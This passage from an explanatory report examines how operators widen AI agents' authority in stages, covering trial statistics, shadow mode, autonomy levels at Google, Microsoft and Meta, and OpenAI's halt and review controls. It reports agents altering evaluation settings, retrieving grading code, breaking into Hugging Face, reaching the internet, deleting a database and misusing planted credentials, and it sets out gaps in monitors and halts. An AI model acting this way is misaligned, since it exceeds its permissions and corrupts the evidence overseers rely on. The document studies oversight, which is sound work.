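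Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that an agent must show a sustained and statistically significant success rate on gold data before it gains authority, but they don't report the agents' scores or the required rate. Outsiders can therefore judge the procedure but not how well Google's agents perform under it.

### How many clean trials are enough

A run without failures is less reassuring than it looks. Let *p* be the agent's true failure rate, and suppose that trials are independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5%:

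**(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

**p ≈ 3 ÷ n**

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at 10 incidents a week |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 3 weeks |
| 300 | About 1% | 30 weeks |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | Nearly 6 years |

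An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 trials in a row about one time in 20. If a team tests ten versions with that failure rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes all 300 trials. A team that picks a version because it passed every trial should therefore test it again on new incidents. If an agent fails once, the team needs about 475 trials instead of 300 to be equally confident that its failure rate is below 1%.

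Even large tests can miss rare failures. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found three incidents in which its models reached the production systems of outside organizations. At that rate, about one in 47,000, a test of 3,000 runs would have a 94% chance of finding no such incidents.

AI developers can run larger tests than most operators can. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI simulated the use of that model on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and saw no attempts to get around an automated safeguard. If every task had offered an opportunity to do so, the upper bound would be about one attempt in 18,000 tasks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advises readers to consider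 such results together with findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The bound holds only if the agent behaves in production as it did in the trials, and a larger *n* does not ensure that.

Changes to the system weaken the inference for a similar reason. A team with 10 incidents a week that replaces its agent's model every two months would collect fewer than 90 live trials of each version, enough for a bound of about 3.4%. Replaying recorded incidents is much faster, and Google's use of recent ones keeps the test close to the current infrastructure. But even recent incidents may not resemble the next one. That may be part of the reason that, in VentureBeat's survey, 61% of the organizations that test AI before release had seen a system pass and then fail customers. Recorded incidents can also end up in the agent's instructions. AI Operator uses examples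 of how experts investigated similar past incidents, so Google has to keep those incidents out of the test.

Related incidents reduce the amount of evidence. If one faulty release sets off ten alerts and the agent clears all ten with the same rollback, the team has learned little more than it would have from one. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as

**n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)**

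where *m* is the number of alerts per outage and *r* is the correlation between results within an outage, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With 300 alerts from 30 outages and an *r* of 0.5, the team has the equivalent of about 55 trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. A test without failures cannot reveal *r*, because every result is the same. The cautious choice is to count outages instead of alerts, which gives 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. Repeated runs on one benchmark problem need the same treatment.

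The failure rate also doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. Suppose 290 of the 300 clean trials were service restarts and only 10 were changes to storage. The overall bound is 1%, but the bound for storage changes is about 26% because it is based on only 10 trials. This record is good evidence that the agent can restart services safely, but almost no evidence that it can safely change storage, where a mistake could destroy data. Operators should run the calculation separately for each type of action. They will rarely have enough trials of the most dangerous types, and will have to rely on backups and access limits for those instead.

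### Shadow operation

An operator can test an agent on live incidents without risking a bad change by running it in shadow mode. The agent receives real alerts and chooses repairs, the system records its choices without executing them, and engineers handle the incidents as usual. Afterwards, the team compares the agent's choices with what the engineers did. This shows how quickly the agent responds to real incidents, how often it leaves a case to a person, how it copes with incomplete data, and whether its proposals would have broken any fixed rules.

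The engineers should not see the agent's choice until they have made their own. Otherwise they may adopt it, which would inflate the rate of agreement. Two of Google's arrangements come close to shadow operation but let the engineer see the agent's output before deciding. AI Alert investigates alerts and cannot change anything, but it adds its findings to the alert that the engineer reads. AI Operator shows its proposals for critical operations to the engineer who must approve them, so the approval rate reflects how persuasive the proposals are as well as how good they are.

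Shadow operation cannot show what the agent's actions would have done. Suppose a group of machines starts returning errors at 2:00 p.m. At 2:02 the agent chooses to drain the group, and at 2:05 the engineer restarts a program on it. The errors stop at 2:07. The record shows that the two disagreed, but draining the group might have ended the errors three minutes sooner, or it might have overloaded the other machines. When the agent and the engineer choose the same repair, the evidence is stronger because that repair was carried out, though the system might have recovered without it.

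The problem grows with each step. Once the engineer has acted, the agent observes a system the engineer has changed, so its second decision is no longer the one it would have faced alone. In SREGym, Stratus repaired many systems only after several attempts. Shadow operation would record the first attempt as wrong and miss the eventual repair, any damage done along the way, and any loops in which the agent reacts to the effects of its own changes.

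An agent in shadow operation executes nothing, so it never sees a command fail. The PocketOS agent deleted a database after a credential did not work, and Kaya and colleagues found that agents used a planted administrator's credential mostly after the database had refused a request. An agent might therefore have a spotless record in shadow operation only because it never had a command refused.

A simulated copy of the system can supply some of the missing information. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a framework for responding to security incidents, which can test proposed actions in such a copy. The framework outperformed frontier models on every measure, and the paper attributes this to the steps in which the model predicts an action's consequences and learns from feedback. But a copy reproduces only what its builders included. If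 they left out failing disks, an agent that restarts the system will appear to have fixed a fault that would return in production.

Operators can also test an agent on the live system using isolated test traffic. In one of the studies that Wu and colleagues review, Marcano and colleagues introduced faults at production scale but confined them to this kind of traffic. An agent could try to repair such faults with real commands and permissions, and the operator could see whether the system recovered. The operator would have to confine the repair to test traffic too, which is possible if the agent switches off a feature for test orders only, but not if it restarts a database that test and real orders share.

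## Widening an AI system's authority in stages

Once an agent passes its tests, its operator can widen its authority in stages, first taking its advice, then letting it act with approval, and later letting it handle some kinds of incident alone. Google and Microsoft describe this path with autonomy levels, each defined by which steps the machine performs and which a person performs. However, the best-documented moves from advice to control predate today's agents and involved much narrower systems.

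### Google's five levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues define their levels by who performs each step of handling an incident. The table's last column covers incidents that need several repairs in sequence, where someone has to judge the result of each repair before choosing the next step.

| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves | Executes | Directs a multi-step repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
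| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The paper's text makes clear that a person only approves the repair at L2, although the table's label for the approval column, "Mitigate", could suggest that the person carries it out. The paper is also inconsistent about L0. Its table assigns monitoring to software, as above, but its text describes all work at L0 as human and adds automated monitoring at L1.

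The conditions for moving up become stricter. L1 mostly requires investigation tools that engineers actually use. For L2, Google needs a safe way to execute actions and confidence that the agent reliably proposes correct ones. L3 is the critical step because nobody checks an action before it happens. The agent must show high precision on well-defined scenarios, measured against Google's expert-checked incident records, and riskier actions require stronger evidence. At L4, the agent must try a repair, watch the result, adjust its approach if necessary and continue until the system is stable.

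AI Operator works at L3 when it repairs minor incidents alone and at L2 when it needs an engineer's consent for critical operations. The level therefore depends on the action rather than the agent, and Google's gateway can move a request from L3 to L2 at the last moment if it detects unusual risk. If AI Operator cannot find the cause of an incident, it hands the case to an engineer with a record of its investigation. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want L3 to cover routine problems such as a local shortage of capacity, but they don't explain who decides that an incident is minor. Wrongly calling an incident minor would let the agent skip an approval it needs.

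Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that advisory tools at L1 cut time to mitigation by 10% and about 44%, so neither figure measures autonomous repair. Malik does measure it, and reports that Azure's network agents resolve incidents in minutes instead of hours, about a hundred times as fast as people did. But the agents handle the best-understood failures, which people probably also resolved faster than average.

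Level numbers mean different things at different companies. On Malik's scale for Azure's network, a Level 1 agent needs approval before it acts, a Level 2 agent acts first and people review the results, and a Level 3 agent handles approved categories without people. At Google, a Level 2 agent still needs approval. The top levels differ even more. Google's L4 agent manages a whole incident, while Malik's Level 4 agent can refine its own procedures, so they may no longer be the ones it followed when it qualified for that level.

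Malik promotes an agent after it meets thresholds on five measures for a minimum period, but does not publish the thresholds. The measures are the agent's success rate (the share of incidents it resolves correctly without human intervention), its average time to resolution, its rate of unnecessary or incorrect actions, how often the system reverses its changes, and how often people override it. Some of these measures depend on the agent's current level. An agent that needs approval for everything resolves nothing without human intervention, so its success rate cannot justify its first promotion. At Level 3, people may rarely override an agent only because they aren't watching it.

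### From advice to control in data-centre cooling

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for data centres. Operators vetted the recommendations and applied them by hand. By August 2018, a new version was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres under the operators' supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators' feedback prompted the change. The operators had learned better practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

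The direct controller repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

1. It collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. The controller discards settings in which it has low confidence or that break the operators' safety constraints, then picks the ones with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. The data centre's local control system checks the choice against its own constraints and applies it.

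Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. Two of them, the confidence estimate and the double check of constraints, are part of the cycle. The other six deal with failure. The system monitors itself for violations and, if it finds one, switches gradually to a neutral state to avoid a sudden change in cooling. The cloud software stays in constant contact with the site. Conventional control rules remain ready to take over, and an operator can override the AI or switch it off at any time.

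When Google let the controller apply its own choices, it also limited the controller to a narrower range of operating conditions, giving up some savings for safety. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured. An operator can make the same trade with an agent, for example by removing the approval step only for changes below a certain size.

When direct control began, cooling took 12% less energy per unit than it had before AI control. About nine months later, the saving was roughly 30%. Gamble and Gao credit the growth in training data, from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The season may also have contributed, since one operator said the AI learned to use winter weather to produce colder water. Both percentages come from the period of direct control, so they show that the controller improved but don't compare direct control with advice. They also cover only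 cooling, not a data centre's total electricity use. Gamble and Gao published their account after only months of direct control, too early to show whether the savings lasted or whether operators later took back any authority.

### Programs that decide whether a release continues

Software releases provide a longer record. At Microsoft's Azure, hundreds of releases a day spread from test machines to whole regions. Release managers used to collect evidence from separate monitoring programs and settle doubts by email and approval from several parties. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the program that took over most of this work. Gandalf looks for unusual faults, identifies which current releases probably caused them, and issues a "go" or "no-go" decision. After a "no-go", the deployment software automatically stops the release, and the responsible team receives the evidence.

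Gandalf makes a quick decision in about five minutes, based on faults that appear within an hour of an update. A slower analysis takes about three hours and covers 30 days, because some faults appear later. In one case, machines began to crash more than 24 hours after an update to their network software.

In 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. Its precision was 92.4%. The paper reports 100% recall because no bad release caused a severe outage, but that figure does not count minor faults that got through. Gandalf also judged more than 1,200 regional releases of Azure's management services. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. The paper gives recall as 99.8%, which seems to be the share of all releases without a missed fault. By the usual definition, catching 37 of 39 faulty releases is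 a recall of about 95%, which is still strong. Gandalf also cut deployment times by more than half.

People could overrule Gandalf, and in one case they were wrong to. Gandalf had stopped an update to a service that allocates computing resources because faults had appeared in a different component. The service's team said the faults were unrelated, and the release manager bypassed the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and this time the team investigated and found a fault in its own code. Experiences like this won over sceptical engineers. Many teams widened Gandalf's authority by choosing to require its approval before a release could enter the next region.

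By July 2026, Azure had a broader system, called Brain, that pauses harmful releases. According to Microsoft's *Meet Brain* (2026), Brain continuously assesses the health of Azure's services and sends the same assessment to the programs that control releases, assign incidents and notify customers, which use it without running their own checks. This saves time when the assessment is right, but a wrong one could stop a good release, alert the wrong engineers and mislead customers all at once.

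Meta automated releases in steps as well. The first version of Conveyor, its deployment tool, required an engineer to start each release, and the second could start releases on a schedule. In early 2018, Meta's teams deployed 47% of services without any automation tool and 41% with a tool and a manual check. By 2023, Meta had fully automated nearly all release pipelines for services in containers.

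The largest services were slower to give up human confirmation. Grubic and colleagues found that a person still had to confirm the final, large-scale stage in 28.2% of these services' pipelines, compared with 3.5% for regular services, mainly because no setting of their complex health checks kept both false alarms and missed faults low. In 41.3% of the largest services' deployments, the checks raised an alarm and a person let the release proceed. Grubic and colleagues count these as false alarms on the assumption that the person was right, so they would also have counted the release manager who bypassed Gandalf as right.

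Even fully automated releases can depend on people being available. Some Meta teams schedule them for the morning so that engineers have the day to deal with a failure. One storage service updates itself only between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. on workdays.

Meta has since added a language model that scores the risk of a code change. Some teams used to block most changes during sensitive periods, such as the holiday shopping week, and now use the score to let lower-risk changes through. Meta (2025) reports that during one event in 2024, developers made more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". Without a count of the incidents, outsiders cannot judge how well the score worked. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), who developed the score, argue that at Meta's scale no release team can decide what should go out, so responsibility falls to the engineers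 who write and review each change. The score lets those engineers make more changes during a freeze, but which changes count as safe then depends partly on a model.

### A written rule for promotion and demotion

Operators can also write the conditions for each level into software. AIP's *Agent Graduation Ladder* describes one such scheme for agents on Kubernetes clusters. Every agent sends its requests through AIP, which determines the agent's level and what happens to the request. The thresholds below are defaults that a cluster's administrator can change.

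| Level | Minimum recent accuracy | Minimum executed requests | What happens to a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | None | None | People grade it, and nothing runs |
| Advisor | 70% | 0 | It runs if a person approves |
| Supervised | 85% | 20 | It runs if a person approves |
| Trusted | 92% | 50 | It runs if it passes the policy rules |
| Autonomous | 97% | 100 | It runs if it passes the policy rules |

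In the documentation's invented example, an agent diagnoses shortages of machines and asks to raise the limit on a group's size. A reviewer grades each diagnosis as correct, partly correct or incorrect, and a partly correct one earns half a point. Seven correct, two partly correct and one incorrect diagnosis give

**(7 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 10 = 80%**

which is enough for Advisor. The score covers the last 50 grades. An agent must meet both minimums to move up, but only accuracy can move it down, once its score falls more than two percentage points below the minimum for its current level. The gap prevents an agent near a threshold from switching back and forth. The administrator also sets a ceiling for each resource, so an agent can reach Trusted and still need approval to change the size of a machine group.

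AIP keeps approval separate from grading, and only the grade affects the agent's level. An engineer might approve a change at 2 a.m. because the emergency is real, and a colleague might grade the diagnosis the following Monday. This separation is sensible, since Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. If approvals counted as evidence of accuracy, an inattentive reviewer could raise an agent's level by approving its requests without checking them.

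The promotion rule has two weaknesses. First, an agent with good diagnoses and bad repairs could reach Trusted, because the accuracy score measures only diagnoses. AIP records how many executed requests succeeded, but the rule requires only a minimum number of executed requests, even if they failed. Second, the accuracy score combines every type of request, whereas Malik's system can demote an agent for one category of incident and leave its authority over the others unchanged.

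Fifty grades is also a small sample. An agent with 46 correct diagnoses out of 50 meets the 92% minimum, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 97%. An agent with a true accuracy of 85% has about an 11% chance of getting at least 46 right in any given 50. Because AIP recalculates the score as new grades arrive, such an agent would get many chances to reach the threshold.

Demotion can be slow for the same reason. Suppose a Trusted agent with a score of 93% receives a new model that is right only 82% of the time. On average, its score would fall below the 90% demotion threshold after about 14 new grades. At five grades a week, roughly the rate in the documentation's example, that would take nearly three weeks, and the agent's requests would still run without approval during that time. If reviewers stopped grading, the score would not fall at all. An operator could avoid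 these delays by requiring human approval again whenever an agent's model changes or its grades become too old.

The documentation describes a similar decline after a model update, in which the agent falls to Supervised with a score of 82%. The documentation's own thresholds would put the agent at Advisor, but the mistake makes no practical difference because both levels require approval. Requests already in progress continue after a demotion, whereas Santos-Grueiro's commit-time check would stop a request if its authority lapsed before the request took effect.

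### Whether the conditions carry over to general-purpose agents

The systems that gained authority at Google, Microsoft and Meta had limited actions, quick feedback and something to fall back on.

| System | What it could do alone | When the result became visible | What was available if it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling controller | Choose settings within fixed limits | At the next reading, five minutes later | Conventional control rules and an operator |
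| Gandalf | Stop a release or let it continue | Usually within hours, sometimes after days | The old version on machines not yet updated |
| Conveyor | Continue or reverse a release | Usually minutes or hours after each stage | The earlier version |
| AI Operator at L3 | Carry out repairs for minor incidents | After a set waiting period | An engineer with a record of the investigation |

A system's actions can be numerous and still be limited. The cooling controller chose among billions of possibilities, but all of them were settings for the same equipment. The site could check each one against fixed limits and use energy consumption as a single measure of success. An agent with a command line can delete a file, open a network port or rewrite a backup schedule, and no single measure of success covers all three. Some results also take a long time to appear, as when a bad backup schedule does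 no visible harm until someone needs the backup months later.

The cooling controller also produced far more evidence. It made a decision every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year, although consecutive decisions were closely related. An agent that handles ten incidents a week sees about 520 a year, spread over many kinds of problem, and its operator may replace its model several times in that period.

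The fallback differs too. When the AI stopped controlling the cooling, conventional rules could take over immediately and run it adequately, though less efficiently. If a coding agent stops halfway through a database migration, no older program can finish it, so an engineer has to take over and must first work out what the agent did.

Google's published uses of a more general agent reflect this difference. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) demonstrates a command-line agent that assists an engineer at every stage of a simulated incident, from the first alert to the final report. AI Operator, by contrast, can act alone because Google confines it to particular types of repair. An operator can therefore widen a general-purpose model's authority in stages by letting it act alone on one more type of action at a time. This gives up some of the model's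 flexibility, since an agent cannot build a track record on actions that nobody anticipated.

### Whether each stage makes the next hard to refuse

Operators who accept an advisory tool may find it hard to stop its authority from growing. The cooling case offers some support for this worry, as its operators wanted automatic control because good advice had created more work for them. At Azure, engineers who at first doubted Gandalf later required its approval.

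Companies also describe the middle stages as temporary. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say that L2 may be a short-lived way to build trust, and they treat human hesitancy as an obstacle to reaching L3. They argue that Google needs agents that act as well as advise to hold the cost of operations steady while developers produce four times as much code. Microsoft's *AIOps Unleashed* (2025), a conference talk about Azure, describes a mix of manual work, automation and AI as the reality until full automation arrives. An engineer at such a company who wants to stay at L2 has to argue against the company's plan to automate further.

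Other policies can add to the pressure by increasing the work of manual checking. Meta, for example, requires frequent releases. A team that has not updated a busy service for 30 days receives a ticket, and the matter goes to managers after 63 days. The policy doesn't forbid manual checks, but a team that releases weekly has to do them about four times as often as one that releases monthly.

Yet some teams refused full automation because their health checks were not good enough. More than a quarter of the pipelines for Meta's largest services still had a human confirmation step five years after the company began moving most of its releases to full automation. Google's rules for adopting AI in operations, which Malesevic and Heiser (2026) set out in a companion post to the paper, likewise do not require an agent to replace ordinary automation that already works well. These examples suggest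 that teams most readily let an AI system act on its own advice when the advice is good and applying it by hand is tedious, which is also when doing so makes the most sense.

Taking authority back is probably harder than refusing to extend it. Suppose agents resolve 90 of every 100 incidents, roughly the rate Malik reports for well-understood failures. If all the agents go back to only giving advice after a spike in failures, engineers have ten times as many incidents to resolve. A company that has reduced its staff to match the normal workload may have little choice but to restore the agents' authority. Google requires a backup for its operations agents, either automated or manual, and plans for AI failures. An operator can test such a plan by occasionally withdrawing an agent's authority for a day and seeing whether the engineers keep up, which also gives them practice.

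The published cases are a biased sample, because companies tend to write about projects that succeeded. A team that gave an AI direct control and then went back to using it only for advice would have less reason to publish. The cases show that people can refuse, but not how often they wanted to refuse and gave in.

An operator can make it easier to refuse an agent more authority by deciding in advance how much it may gain over each resource and who may change that limit. In AIP's example, an agent earns Trusted status after six months, but a ceiling on its authority over machine groups means a person must still approve every change to them. The agent's good record makes raising the ceiling attractive, but the agent can't gain more authority until the administrator reviews that record and decides to allow it. The administrator raises the ceiling but bars the agent from the most sensitive group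 of machines.

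## Decisions about training, testing and releasing AI models

A limit on an agent's authority is useful only if the agent cannot alter the records that the administrator reads before raising that limit. In most companies the agent's work does not involve those records, but at an AI developer it may, because agents there write training code, monitor training runs, repair the programs that test models and analyse the results.

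Suppose an agent has to speed up a slow safety test and does so by cutting the time allowed for each attempt. The model under test now fails more of the dangerous tasks it could have completed with more time, so its danger score falls and the people deciding on its release conclude that it is safer than it is. The agent in this example only made a mistake, but an agent trying to get the model released could have made the same edit and produced the same results.

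Agents can also affect computing resources and their own successors. An agent that helps schedule experiments could favour the ones it proposed, although a quota would limit that. An agent that selects training examples influences how the next model behaves, including how openly it writes out its reasoning, which is one of the things monitors read. Customers complain about a broken shop checkout even when monitoring shows no fault, but a corrupted safety test may prompt no complaints until the model is in use.

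### Agents that changed evaluation settings

According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents at the company built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers on 19 July 2026. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report on how its researchers use agents, adds that on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training. It later restored the service with significant additional restrictions.

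Earlier that month, other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full capabilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

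If METR is right, training that rewards high scores may be enough to make an agent look for the grader, so a developer can expect this kind of failure without assuming the AI is hostile. The Hugging Face case gives little evidence of how often it happens, since agents on a hacking test with reduced safeguards are much more likely to hack something than agents repairing a data pipeline.

The altered settings matter even if they changed no scores, because staff have to work out which tests were affected and rerun them. Staff can trust their list of affected tests only if the agents could not edit the record of changes. A developer therefore needs to keep test settings, grading code and logs where the agents it tests cannot change them, much as PocketOS needed backups that its agent could not delete.

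### Reviews before staff use and before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards undergo a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a summary by 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection | Checks before the stage begins |
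|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines without an internet connection | Isolation and monitoring | – |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages on Slack, OpenAI's source code and internal infrastructure | The model's own trained behaviour, programs that block dangerous requests, and monitoring | Tests of the model's behaviour, some of them on replayed coding sessions, and of how easy it is to monitor |
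| External deployment | The tasks and systems of outside users | Trained behaviour, blocking programs, and investigation of suspicious use afterwards | More safety tests and automated attacks, plus outside testers for the most capable models |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not yet trust a model's trained behaviour to prevent harm. The models have not finished their safety training, and training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. OpenAI can also run far more agents at once in research than customers do, such as the 10,000 it set to work on one mathematical problem.

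Internal deployment is probably the most important of these moves for authority. Before the public sees the model, it can already access the systems that will build its successor, and OpenAI calls the step a large change in risk. Company rules have tended to concentrate on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied its risk assessment to released models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. A review before staff use requires a decision at the point where the company's own evidence first comes at risk.

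OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument for safety of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour.

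A safety case would make a reviewer's job easier by stating which evidence supports which claim. It would also show how much the argument depends on the tests. If the case for continuing a run cites a low rate of cheating, but agents had access to the settings of the cheating test, the conclusion could be wrong even if the argument is well structured.

### Which decisions people make

According to OpenAI's September report, people choose what the company researches and which findings it follows up, and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the most capable models. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after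 the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting this framework, so the names and steps may change.

Software makes some decisions about training. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of models in training and, depending on the risk, either alert someone or pause the training job themselves.

| Decision at OpenAI | Who or what makes it |
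|---|---|
| Which ideas and results to pursue | People |
| Whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system | People |
| Which safeguards a high-risk model needs before release | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, and leadership approves or rejects |
| Whether to stop a research job that has reached the internet | Software stops it and calls security staff |
| Whether to stop a job for other suspicious behaviour | A monitoring model pauses it or alerts staff |
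| Whether a staff member's coding agent may take a risky step | An automatic reviewer sends the step back to the staff member |
| Whether to publish an incident when staff disagree | The Safety Advisory Group |

Software at OpenAI can stop work without human approval, while people decide whether to take major steps forward, such as releasing a model. This division of authority is sensible because a mistaken pause wastes computing time but staff can reverse it, whereas a mistaken release may be impossible to take back. The division is less clear for small steps, because the automatic reviewer in effect approves every coding action it doesn't flag.

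People also have to decide when stopped work may start again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how, after the July incident, the company reviewed paused research jobs one by one before letting them resume. In each review, a person made the kind of admission decision that Borg makes automatically thousands of times a day.

There is some evidence that leaders can refuse a release in practice. In September, OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Leaders who approve releases also answer for the company's revenue, so a refusal that delays a product is stronger evidence of this power than approvals are. But this is only one case, and the tests had given a warning. Reviewers would find it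 harder to refuse a model if the evidence looked good because something had altered it.

### Halting a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks the research jobs that draw on a model, whether they train it, test it or use it to process data. A halt works as follows:

1. A monitor or a member of staff decides that a job should stop, and Control Room receives the job's identifier.
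2. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks for output from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses.

The last step can take up to 35 seconds because the software that runs the model briefly stores earlier permission checks. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. Since the refusal comes from this software, a halt does not depend on a researcher having built a stop function into the experiment.

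Cutting off an agent's model differs from Google's "Red Button", which governs actions that pass through one gateway. Without output from its model, an agent cannot choose a next step, even if it holds a credential that nobody knew about. However, a program it has already started might keep running, so cutting off the model may not end the harm.

Software can also do a lot in thirty-five seconds. The PocketOS agent's deletion took nine seconds, and 10,000 agents that each acted once every ten seconds could take 35,000 actions before the last one stopped. Control Room can therefore limit a problem that builds up over minutes or hours, but the isolation of the research machines has to prevent sudden ones.

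If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. An operator of a live service might hesitate to accept that, because a fault in the safety system would cut off every customer. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down the models it serves to the public, so a fault in Control Room should interrupt only experiments, which can wait, and not affect customers.

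On 20 September, an agent on a training task gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job 2.5 hours after that. Control Room would have saved nearly all of those hours if staff spent most of them trying to shut down a job with no central control, but very little if they spent most of them working out what the agent was doing.

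A default can also shorten the time people take to decide. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would halt a flagged process if staff could not clear the alert within 30 minutes. The September job ran far longer, which suggests that the rule either did not yet cover it or did not work as intended. An automatic deadline is still a good idea, because the process stops if staff can't decide. Under the procedure OpenAI described in November, a job that reaches the internet stops automatically, and people look into it afterwards.

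OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

### Where the computing power goes after a restriction

Restricting one model does not necessarily slow a company down. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and OpenAI required staff to run it only in more secure research environments. In the training jobs OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the next week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

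Those percentages imply that Astra-class work had been using roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers mostly moved on to other experiments. The restriction served its purpose of containing one model, but it would have disappointed anyone who hoped it would also give safety staff time to catch up. A cluster's scheduler will fill idle machines unless someone configures it not to. Slowing development as a whole therefore requires a quota on total computing, rather than a restriction on one model.

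Safety measures also use computing power. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has an overhead of about 20%. An agent assigned to make a cluster more efficient might well treat that as waste, so agents shouldn't be able to change the share of computing power reserved for monitoring.

### How success varies by task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%.

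AI agents' success rates vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the software that runs a finished model and returns its answers.

These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to give agents. The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from people learning what to delegate. In its September analysis, OpenAI also used an agent to judge whether other agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

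A low success rate does not always make delegation a waste of time. Let *s* be the agent's chance of success, *T* the time a person would need for the task and *t* the time a person needs to check the agent's work. If a failed attempt is worthless and the checker always recognizes one, delegation saves time when

**s × T > t**

The table applies OpenAI's rates to a hypothetical task that would take a person three hours.

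| Type of task | Success rate | Longest check that still saves time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| Average for two- to four-hour tasks | 46% | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Writing code that serves models | 25% | 45 minutes |

A developer could therefore reasonably let an agent draft serving code even if three in four drafts fail, provided that tests and an engineer can reject the failures within 45 minutes. This reasoning supports letting the agent write the code but not release it. The formula also no longer applies if failures get past these checks, because they may cause an outage that offsets the time saved.

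Changes to serving code need human approval for another reason. Control Room enforces its halts in the software that runs OpenAI's models, so a mistake in closely related code could weaken the company's ability to stop its agents. That risk justifies human approval even when the agent making the change has a 95% success rate.

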